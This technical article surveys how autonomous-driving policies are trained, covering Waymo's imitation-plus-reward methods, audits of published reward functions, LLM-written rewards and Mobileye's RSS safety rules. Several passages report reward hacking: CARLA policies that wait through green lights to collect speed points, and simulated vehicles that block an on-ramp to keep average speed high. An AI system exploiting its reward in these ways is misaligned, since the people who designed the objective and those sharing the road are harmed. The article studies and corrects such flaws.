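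The result makes sense because M0 was trained to stay close to the human path, which is also what the test measures. M4 follows that path somewhat less closely in exchange for being better at avoiding collisions and recovering from errors, and a test on recordings of competent driving barely measures either skill.

Waymo also had M4 drive a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on its private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. M4 did not replace the company's planner, which Waymo said at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning and had been refined by engineers over 10 million miles on public roads. Bansal and his colleagues conceded that ChauffeurNet was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. It could not make U-turns, and it was sometimes too aggressive in unfamiliar situations. They expected further progress to come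 from exploring rare and difficult scenarios in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, which they had avoided because it needs a realistic model of how other road users behave.

### BC-SAC: imitation with a reward for keeping clear

Four years later, a team from Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley, tried that combination. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy learned from the recordings and also from its own attempts to drive the same scenes in a simulator. It was trained to maximise

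E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is the usual RL objective, taken over the policy's own simulated drives. The second is taken over the recordings. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the human took, so the second term rises as the policy becomes more likely to do the same. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms guide the policy in situations that resemble the recordings, but only the reward guides it elsewhere.

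The name combines behavioural cloning, another term for plain imitation, with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL method. In SAC, one network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives.

Because imitation supplies ordinary driving manners, the reward could be short. It has two parts, which are added together at each step:

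R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the result between −2 and 0. A gap of 0.4 metres to another vehicle gives a collision reward of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. If the car is also 0.3 metres inside the road edge, e is −0.3, the off-road reward is −0.7, and the total for the step is −1.3. If the car is at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and at least a metre inside the road edge, the total is 0.

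BC-SAC penalises near misses, which ChauffeurNet's overlap loss did not. The penalty begins at a distance shorter than the Highway Code's 1.5 metres for cyclists, so a pass at 1.1 metres incurs none. The reward for contact is −1 per step regardless of impact speed, a common weakness in reward design.

Lu and his colleagues compared this graded reward with a binary one that gives −1 when the car hits something or leaves the road and 0 otherwise. The graded reward led to fewer such events. The binary reward doesn't penalize passing an object at five centimetres, so the policy learns from it only after the car has hit something or left the road. The graded reward is a form of reward shaping, since it rewards distance as a means to avoiding contact. Small safety margins worked best in these tests, as did balancing the collision term with the off-road term and imitation with reward.

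### Fewer failures in hard scenes, less progress everywhere

The team compared BC-SAC with three other methods. Behavioural cloning (BC) learns only from the recordings, and SAC learns only from the reward. MGAIL also imitates human driving, but it trains in closed loop. A second network learns to tell the policy's simulated drives from human ones, and the policy trains until the two are hard to distinguish. The figures below are for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of scenes. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road at least once, and route progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's.

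| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL and 40 per cent less often than SAC. The reward and the recordings evidently had different effects. SAC, which learned without recordings, swerved and accelerated abruptly, while BC-SAC steered and accelerated much like the human drivers.

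Across all scenes, BC-SAC lost its advantage over MGAIL. MGAIL's failure rate was 0.36 percentage points lower, but that gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, and each method had only three runs. The difference in progress is harder to attribute to such variation, since BC-SAC covered about 88 per cent of the distance that the human drivers did and MGAIL covered almost 97 per cent.

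BC-SAC could be safer partly because it drives less far, since a car that covers less road in ten seconds meets fewer hazards. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAC was even slower and failed more often. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety, while a large reward made the results worse.

### Traffic that cannot react

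The table shows that BC-SAC unexpectedly failed more often on the full mix of scenes than on the hardest 1 per cent, as did SAC, by a wider margin. The test sets came from different recordings, which may explain part of this, and the simulator probably explains some of the rest.

Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements. If the policy slows down where the human kept going, the car behind drives into it, because the driver in the recording had no reason to brake. Lu and his colleagues describe one such case, in which SAC slowed in a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind. They used segments of only ten seconds to limit the problem. The imitation term also helps by keeping the policy near the recorded path.

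They also sorted a sample of failures by cause, 40 for each of two methods.

| Cause of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object while moving past it | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and crashed | 1 | 2 |
| Crashed after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly | 7 | 0 |
| Was hit by a replayed vehicle after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

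The last row suggests that replayed traffic makes BC-SAC look worse than it is. In 15 of its 40 failures, another vehicle hit the car after it had departed from the recording, and a real driver might have braked. A replay can't show how many of those crashes would have happened anyway, since cars that slow without an obvious reason do get hit from behind on real roads. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. A driver who gave way to the human in the recording will give way to the policy at the same moment, even if the policy's driving gives them no reason to.

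The lane failures aren't an artefact of this kind, because the reward had no term for lanes or traffic rules and BC-SAC learned those only by imitation. Where imitation and the reward conflict, moving into the next lane to gain clearance can score better than staying put. MGAIL had no lane failures in the sample.

### Difficult scenes as a safety signal

All the results in the method comparison come from policies trained on difficult scenes, and that choice accounts for much of the reduction in failures. MGAIL failed in 7.28 per cent of the hardest scenes when trained on all the recordings and in 4.21 per cent when trained on the hardest tenth, a reduction of 42 per cent. Switching from MGAIL to BC-SAC, with both trained on the hardest tenth, reduced failures by a further 38 per cent. BC-SAC also improved when trained on the hardest tenth instead of all the recordings, from 3.72 to 2.59 per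 cent.

The method for picking those scenes comes from another Waymo team's paper, *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). Waymo routinely tests experimental planners by letting them take over recorded drives in simulation, and flags the runs that go badly. The team trained a network on segments from these existing tests, 5,600 that had led to a collision or near miss and 80,000 that had not, to predict the outcome from the recording alone. They used the network's score, between 0 and 1, as a measure of a scene's difficulty. The score reflects the failures of several planners, so it is less tied to the quirks of any one of them.

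A policy trained on scenes chosen this way still has an ordinary imitation objective with no safety term. People decided that a scene's importance depends on collisions and near misses, and the labels based on that decision influence which scenes the policy is trained on most often.

Bronstein's team had 14,000 hours of driving to choose from. In about half of a random sample they inspected, nothing was moving except Waymo's own car. They trained an imitation policy on different tenths of the data and tested each version on an unfiltered set of scenes:

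- A random tenth gave a collision rate of 1.50 per cent, about the same as the 1.46 per cent from using everything.
- The easiest tenth gave 4.15 per cent.
- The hardest tenth gave 1.23 per cent, but the policy covered less distance and was no better, or worse, than the random-tenth policy in easy scenes.
- A gradual schedule gave 1.25 per cent, about 15 per cent below the rate from using everything, and the lowest overall rate of failures. It began with an even mix and ended with about a third of the examples coming from the hardest tenth of scenes.

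A policy therefore needs easy scenes too, though far fewer than a fleet records. Lu and his colleagues also found that BC did worse on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes when they trained it only on scenes of that difficulty than when they trained it on the hardest 10 per cent (7.66 against 5.79 per cent).

The difficulty score, the collision loss, and the reward all give a scraped bumper the same weight as a fatal crash. Bronstein and colleagues suggested adding severity to the labels. Selecting harder scenes also can't supply anything the fleet never recorded, and even in the hardest scenes the policy copies an expert who got through.

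### What later teams changed

Researchers can now perturb camera footage. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recorded scenes as three-dimensional models and rendered what the cameras would have seen from up to 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead or behind. They discarded perturbations that ended in a collision. From each remaining displaced position, software worked out a new, safe path for the policy to copy. With this training data, the imitation loss no longer pulls the policy towards a crash, as it could in M2.

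*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) instead altered the path of another car in ordinary recordings to put it on a collision course, then computed an escape for the policy to imitate. After training on 100 of these scenes mixed with normal driving, the planner SparseDrive crashed in 28.2 per cent of runs on a separate closed-loop test of dangerous encounters, down from 52.7 per cent. Its open-loop error rose, as ChauffeurNet's had. For a second planner, UniAD, open-loop error on the artificial scenes fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, but the closed-loop collision rate barely changed, from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent.

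Researchers now tailor difficult scenes more closely to the policy being trained. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that scenes designed around each planner's weaknesses lowered collision rates by 16 to 18 percentage points in two planners, compared with 3 to 4 points for data on recovering from errors.

Simulated road users no longer have to follow a script either. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), from Waymo, used RL to make them more realistic, and *DriveZero* (2026) mixes replayed, rule-based and learned traffic in the same scene. An experiment in *World Engine* (2026) shows why this matters for BC-SAC's lost progress. Retraining a planner on synthetic replays of scenes where it had failed raised the share of hard test scenes it got through safely from 74 to 87 per cent, but lowered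 its progress score from 47 to 32. When the simulated traffic in the retraining scenes reacted and varied, the share rose to 89 per cent and progress stayed at about 48.

Developers still combine imitation and reward, usually in two stages. They first train a policy by imitation, then improve it with a reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the second stage by its aim of better closed-loop behaviour. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a system that keeps imitation terms in the second stage, alongside penalties for collisions and for passing too close. *World Engine* instead penalises the policy for moving too far from its imitation-trained version.

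That team also applied its method to Huawei's production driver-assistance system. In simulations of rare scenarios, collisions fell by 45.5 per cent with vehicles cutting in and by 15.8 per cent with pedestrians and cyclists. On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the original policy needed one safety intervention and the retrained policy needed none, but that is too few interventions to show whether one is safer than the other.

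## Nineteen published reward functions put to the test

BC-SAC needed only a two-part reward because it learned the rest of driving from recordings. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone has to learn everything from its reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI examined how well researchers had written such rewards. They calculated how many points reward functions published by others would give to a few simple drives, without training any policies.

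Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving. These included every one they could find from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, plus some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive, so the researchers wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

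The team proposed eight checks that a designer can make without training anything, or after looking at what a trained policy does.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not only for results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even with frequent crashes | All 9 reward functions |
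| Loopholes | Trained policies keep doing something unwanted that earns reward | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort, has no effect on the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
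| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on the checks for shaping, preference order, risk tolerance or loopholes as a fault in the reward function, and a failure on any of the other four checks as a warning.

### Paying for the method instead of the result

Designers use reward shaping because the results of a drive come late. If the only reward arrives after ten minutes, the algorithm has little evidence of which of its thousands of actions helped. The reward functions in the 13 papers therefore added points for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, or took points off for changing lanes. Two more papers had terms that arguably counted as shaping.

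These habits are all reasonable, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Shaping can also speed up learning while lowering the quality of the best policy the algorithm can reach, and a designer who sees only the faster learning may not notice.

There is a safe way to do it, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward whenever the car moves from s to a new situation s′:

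γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole drive, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a short proof that, for drives without an end, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting situation. All drives from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. (For drives that end, the designer also has to set the final potential to zero.)

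The reward function in one of the 19 papers gave 0.5 points for every vehicle overtaken. A car could in principle pass a lorry, drop back and pass it again for another 0.5. If being ahead of the lorry had a potential of 0.5 instead, the car would lose about as many points by dropping back as it had gained by overtaking. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping used a method with such a guarantee, and none identified which of its reward terms were shaping.

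However, it is not always clear what counts as shaping. A penalty for passing a cyclist at less than 1.5 metres is shaping if distance matters only as a way to avoid contact. But a close pass also frightens the rider, which makes distance a result worth measuring in itself. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) recommends combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, such as the time left before a collision at current speeds. Waymo's experiments with BC-SAC support this, since a graded penalty led to fewer failures than a penalty for contact alone. Knox and colleagues allow exceptions with a persuasive justification, and their check is best understood as requiring designers to provide one.

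### A crash halfway or a parked car

To test preference order, the team compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten closely studied reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave more points to the car that crashed. The table shows six of the nine, along with the points for a completed drive.

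| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, imitation followed by RL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Junctions with a clear view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

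CARLA's original reward gave 1 point for each metre of progress and measured collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.00002. The penalty for wrecking the car was therefore smaller than the reward for moving forward a tenth of a millimetre. A car lost 2 points for leaving its lane completely, but if it drove 500 metres before crashing, it received 500 points for progress.

A completed drive earned the most under all nine reward functions, so they give a policy no incentive to seek a crash. The wrong order matters when safe arrival is uncertain, for instance in fog or with a failing sensor. Even if a crash halfway were certain, a reward function with that order would still favor driving over staying parked. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a related case, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the penalties for waiting add up until they exceed the penalty for hitting it.

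The totals are estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed a route length of one kilometre where a paper gave none, and they assumed good driving up to the crash. One of the seven failures came from a racing game, which should not be judged by public-road standards. The calculations also leave out discounting, but including it would hardly improve the results. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only a twentieth of its penalty.

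### How many kilometres a crash is worth

A reward function can score a crash lower than staying parked and still be far too lenient, because a real drive can end in either arrival or a crash. The risk-tolerance check finds the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points for a crash, while a parked car earns nothing. If the car crashes once every K kilometres on average, it earns K points for every crash that loses it C. Driving and parking score the same when K = C. With C = 100, any policy that drives more than 100 kilometres per crash scores better than a parked car.

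The team's method gives the same answer on a 50-kilometre trip. A safe trip earns 50 points and a crash halfway earns 25 − C. If a share p of trips ends safely, the average is zero when

50p + (1 − p)(25 − C) = 0, so p = (C − 25)/(C + 25)

For C = 100, p is 0.6. Out of five trips, three end safely and two end in a crash, so the car covers 150 + 50 = 200 kilometres with two crashes, or 100 kilometres per crash. If C is below 25, a crash halfway earns more reward than parking, so the reward function also fails the simpler comparison.

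C would have to be around 800,000 to put the indifference point at the American average of about one police-reported crash per half million miles. One crash would then cancel the reward from 16,000 safe trips.

The published rewards were nowhere near that. Only two had passed the crash-versus-parked comparison. For the junction reward, the indifference point was 0.11 kilometres per collision. For the crowd-driving system, called LeTS-Drive, it was 1.02 kilometres, although its penalty looks severe: 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting something at v metres a second. Its drives were only about 40 metres long, and a car that stayed still until time ran out lost 120 points, against 31 for a completed drive. Each completed drive was therefore about 89 points better than parking, and a crash was about 2,222 points worse. Twenty-five completed drives, or one kilometre, made up for a crash. (The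 study's appendix gives the crash total as −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, which fits the published result.)

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the crash rates of human drivers. They estimated that a drunk American aged 16 or 17 has 37 times the crash risk of a sober one. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. This implies about 2,000 kilometres per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 for a sober one. The comparison is a little unfair because police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count, but those bumps could not account for a factor of 2,000.

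### Waiting at a green light

Loopholes are harder to find by calculation, because someone has to think of the behaviour first. The classic example is a vehicle that drives in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers. They suspect that researchers had removed such loopholes by trial and error, changing the weights when a trained policy did something absurd. That process catches obvious faults, but it also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. A designer who trains for longer, or elsewhere, doesn't know what behaviour the reward will encourage.

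In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in the reward function of Roach, a widely used RL planner for CARLA. The reward includes points for driving at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, so some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and collect more points at the next red. In most training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still approached green lights unusually slowly.

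CaRL replaces Roach's many terms with one, the percentage of the route that the car completes at each step. Minor violations such as speeding multiply that percentage by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the drive. A route offers 100 points in total, so the car gains nothing by waiting.

CaRL's simple reward gave the algorithm less guidance than Roach's shaped reward. When each update of the network used 256 simulator steps, CaRL's driving score was 21 out of 100 and Roach's was 34. With 1,024 steps per update, CaRL's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because its policy settled into not driving on many routes. Larger updates make it practical to run many simulators at once, and after 300 million steps CaRL reached 64. Some shaping in earlier work may therefore have made up for a shortage of training data.

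CaRL would still fail the crash-versus-parked comparison. A car that crashes loses 1 point and the chance to earn points on the rest of the route, so one that crashes halfway earns about 49 points, while a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that a beginner that crashes constantly would not lose points for starting to drive.

### Why better rewards are hard to write

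That choice points to the main practical objection to Knox and colleagues' advice. With a realistic crash penalty, an untrained policy correctly learns that it should not drive and never improves. Very large penalties for rare events also make the learning signal noisy, which is part of Mobileye's case for keeping safety rules outside the learned policy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

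People also disagree about the true value, because passengers, pedestrians, regulators and taxi companies want different things and local driving customs vary. The team proposes pricing every outcome in money, since governments already price small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020, so a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a death would cost $11.60. This lets people debate the weights, but it doesn't settle who should bear which risks.

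Even simple outcomes can be hard to measure. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

The checks take expert time. Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than this manual one, and they consider it impractical to search by hand for every behaviour a reward might encourage. They suggest that software that generates dangerous scenarios could be a first step towards automatic validation. They also found that most rewards added up their terms, and that many gave a collision the same penalty at any speed. Shaping is also still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards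 in CARLA for lane alignment and smooth steering, and a small bonus for each time step without a collision, which a car can keep earning while parked.

### Checking and repairing rewards with human choices

Muslimani and colleagues turned the preference-order check into a score. A person and the reward function each rank the same drives, and the score runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. In their example, a safe drive earns 10 points, parking 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so it ranks above parking, though most people would prefer parking. The other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

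Eleven RL practitioners tried the score in a small grid game about finding food and water. When choosing between two reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, and nobody has such a measure for driving. The score also counts every pair in the ranking equally, so a reward function that misorders only the pair involving a crash can still score almost perfectly.

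Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human choices to correct a reward instead of grading it. In their example, a reward for high average traffic speed can lead vehicles to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody joins and slows the traffic. Their method trains a policy on the flawed reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. A second network then learns a correction to add to the original reward. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the correction mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour people rejected. Elsewhere, it changes the reward as little as possible. On reward-hacking benchmarks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated person, who is probably more consistent than real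 people.

Scores based on human ratings can also have loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two in a score that compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The score uses the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path can wander in between. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and combined all the rated paths, using weights that the policy could not influence.

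### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked one to write code that would make a racing car win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, the system trained policies on five of them, and a second model compared the results. A person then described what was wrong with the best result. All ten runs ended with a car that stayed within the limits on contact and leaving the track, compared with three of ten when a language model gave the feedback instead.

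The second model agreed with human judges on 74 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79 per cent). The team also used a version of Muslimani and colleagues' score to discard bad rewards before training, but the score became reliable only after about 100 comparisons, and no run collected more than 40. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Today's best models are far better, so the gap between human and machine feedback may have narrowed. Racing is also an easier test than road driving, because there are no pedestrians and winning is clearly defined.

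In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small language models score each action from 0 to 10 during training. They either added the scores to the simulator's own reward for speed and avoiding collisions, or averaged the two with equal weight. These are the results from 100 test drives of each policy on a simulated fast motorway.

| Reward | Drives without a collision | Average speed |
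|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward only | 79% | 26 m/s |
| Qwen3-14B's marks added | 89% | 23 m/s |
| Qwen3-14B's marks averaged in | 57% | 27 m/s |
| Gemma3-12B's marks added | 91% | 22 m/s |
| Gemma3-12B's marks averaged in | 96% | 22 m/s |

The instructions to both models set a target speed of about 30 metres a second when safe. The choice of model and the way of mixing in its marks changed the result more than adding the marks did, and neither choice has an obvious safety rationale. Some of the improvement may also come from the simulator, where a slow car soon has an empty road around it because the other traffic pulls ahead.

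Newer systems train or adapt models to evaluate camera images. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares the images with written descriptions of safe and unsafe situations, and uses a slower model for scenes that need more interpretation. In *DriveReward* (2026), a reward model trained on one driving dataset raised a policy's score on a different closed-loop benchmark from 40.2 to 51.4. The model's reward in that test was its prediction of an existing hand-written driving score, so a designer would still need to check what value that score assigns to a crash and to a parked car.

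## Mobileye's case for keeping safety rules outside the learned policy

A crash penalty large enough to outweigh the benefits of reckless driving also makes learning noisy. Because of this problem, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a policy should learn how to drive only within safety limits that engineers write and training cannot change. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with driver-assistance cameras and chips. A year later they published a set of such safety limits, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

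### The variance argument

Suppose a policy is learning to overtake. A trip without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a trip with an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by p·r. When p·r is tiny, a policy can gain more from a few extra overtakes than it loses from the extra crashes. The designer therefore has to make r much larger than 1/p to keep the probability of an accident as low as p.

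A penalty of that size greatly increases the variance of the return, which is the total reward R for one trip. Variance measures how widely the returns scatter around their mean, and here

Var[R] ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)² ≈ p·r²

If p is one in a million and r is 10 million, accidents lower the mean return by p·r = 10, but the variance is about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴, or 100 million, which gives a standard deviation of 10,000. Averaging over n trips divides the standard deviation by √n, so it takes about 100 million trips to estimate the mean return to within 1. Those trips would include about 100 accidents. A random count of 100 typically varies by about 10, so even this much driving leaves an error of about 10 per cent in the estimate of how much accidents lower the mean return.

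Training is harder still, because the algorithm must find which change to the policy would raise the mean. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They also pointed out that a learner needs an average of 1/p trips to experience an accident, which is a billion trips at their target of one in a billion.

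### How far the argument holds

The arithmetic is correct, but it matters most late in training. A policy early in training that crashes once in 100 trips will crash 100 times in 10,000 trips, which is plenty to learn from. The noise becomes overwhelming only when crashes are rare, as they must be before a car can drive on public roads.

The argument also assumes that the policy learns about danger only from accidents. With a dense reward, which gives feedback at almost every step, the policy can also learn from near misses, as Waymo's BC-SAC did through its penalty for gaps of less than a metre. This teaches the policy to avoid close passes, but avoiding them may not prevent the rarest accidents. For example, a car that keeps generous gaps in ordinary traffic can still misjudge an overturned lorry.

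Simulation can supply the near misses. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes a generator that learns to create scenes in which a collision is physically avoidable but the driving policy is likely to fail. The generator uses RSS distances to judge what is avoidable, and accounts for cases where steering can prevent a crash but braking alone can't. The Mobileye team had already questioned relying on simulation in 2017, arguing that a simulator that correctly predicts one policy's accident rate may be wrong about the next policy's. The new policy might, once in 100 million trips, make an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulation won't reveal the problem unless the simulated drivers get confused too.

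Oversampling of dangerous scenes reduces the variance directly. Suppose engineers select scenes so that accidents happen with probability q = 0.01 instead of p, and correct for this by multiplying each accident's penalty by p/q. The variance due to accidents falls to about

p²·r²/q = 10² / 0.01 = 10,000

Now 10,000 trips are enough instead of 100 million. But the engineers have to know how common the selected scenes are on real roads. If their figure is off by a factor of two, the estimated penalty for accidents will be too. Any kind of accident they didn't think to include stays as rare in training as before.

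The argument therefore rules out learning safety from a crash penalty and ordinary driving alone. It doesn't show that a policy can't learn to be safe, or that fixed rules are the only solution. Fixed rules also depend on assumptions about rare events.

### Learned desires and a fixed planner

The 2016 design divides the policy into two parts. In the first, a neural network maps the scene to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call Desires. These are a target speed, a position on the road in steps of half a lane, and a label for each nearby vehicle that marks whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or stay clear of it.

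A non-learned planner turns the Desires into a path of ten points covering the next second, choosing the path with the lowest total penalty. For example, if the network has labelled a vehicle "give way", the penalty is zero if the car reaches the crossing point of their paths at least half a second after that vehicle. If the car would get there 0.2 seconds before the vehicle, it is 0.7 seconds too early and the penalty is 0.7.

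Hard constraints exclude any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The network can output an aggressive merge as its goal, but the planner chooses only among paths that meet the constraints.

The team demonstrated the design on a double merge, where two streams of traffic meet and some cars from each side have to cross to the other. The merge takes about 250 decisions at ten a second, and having so many adds noise to the learning. The team therefore arranged the decisions in a tree, starting with whether to change lane and ending with the label for each vehicle. The network could then learn the later choices from episodes of two or three seconds. The team first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used reinforcement learning in simulation. The paper gives no collision rate. The team described the work as a demonstration,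 not a reproducible experiment, because it used Mobileye's proprietary software and data.

The hard constraints in this design apply to predicted positions, so a path that meets every constraint can still end in a crash if another driver does something unexpected. RSS replaces the single prediction with limits on what other drivers might reasonably do.

### Five rules for not causing an accident

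No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, it can't stop one of them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set a different goal, which is that an automated car should never cause an accident. They based RSS on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

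- Do not hit the vehicle in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you can't see well.
- Prevent an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, a car must brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction even if the light is green, provided the car has room to stop. The fifth rule can override traffic law. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page, if an object suddenly appears ahead, the car must swerve into the next lane, even across a lane marking, unless that would cause another collision.

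### The safe following distance

To apply the first rule, the car needs to know how much room to leave. RSS imagines the worst reasonable case. The front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car accelerates for a moment before it responds, then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

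If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared.

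| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Rear car's travel during the response time at its original speed | 10.0 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel because it accelerates | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) | Its braking distance from the new speed, 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| −v_f²/(2·b_max) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 m |
| d | Safe distance | 40.4 m |

That is a gap of about two seconds. Most of it comes from assuming that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear car. If both braked at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be less than 13 metres.

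RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. The distance must be large enough that a small margin remains if both vehicles drift towards each other during the response time and then correct their course. A situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances are both too short. Two cars side by side in separate lanes have no lengthways gap, but they are safe as long as the sideways distance is sufficient.

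### The proper response and the proof

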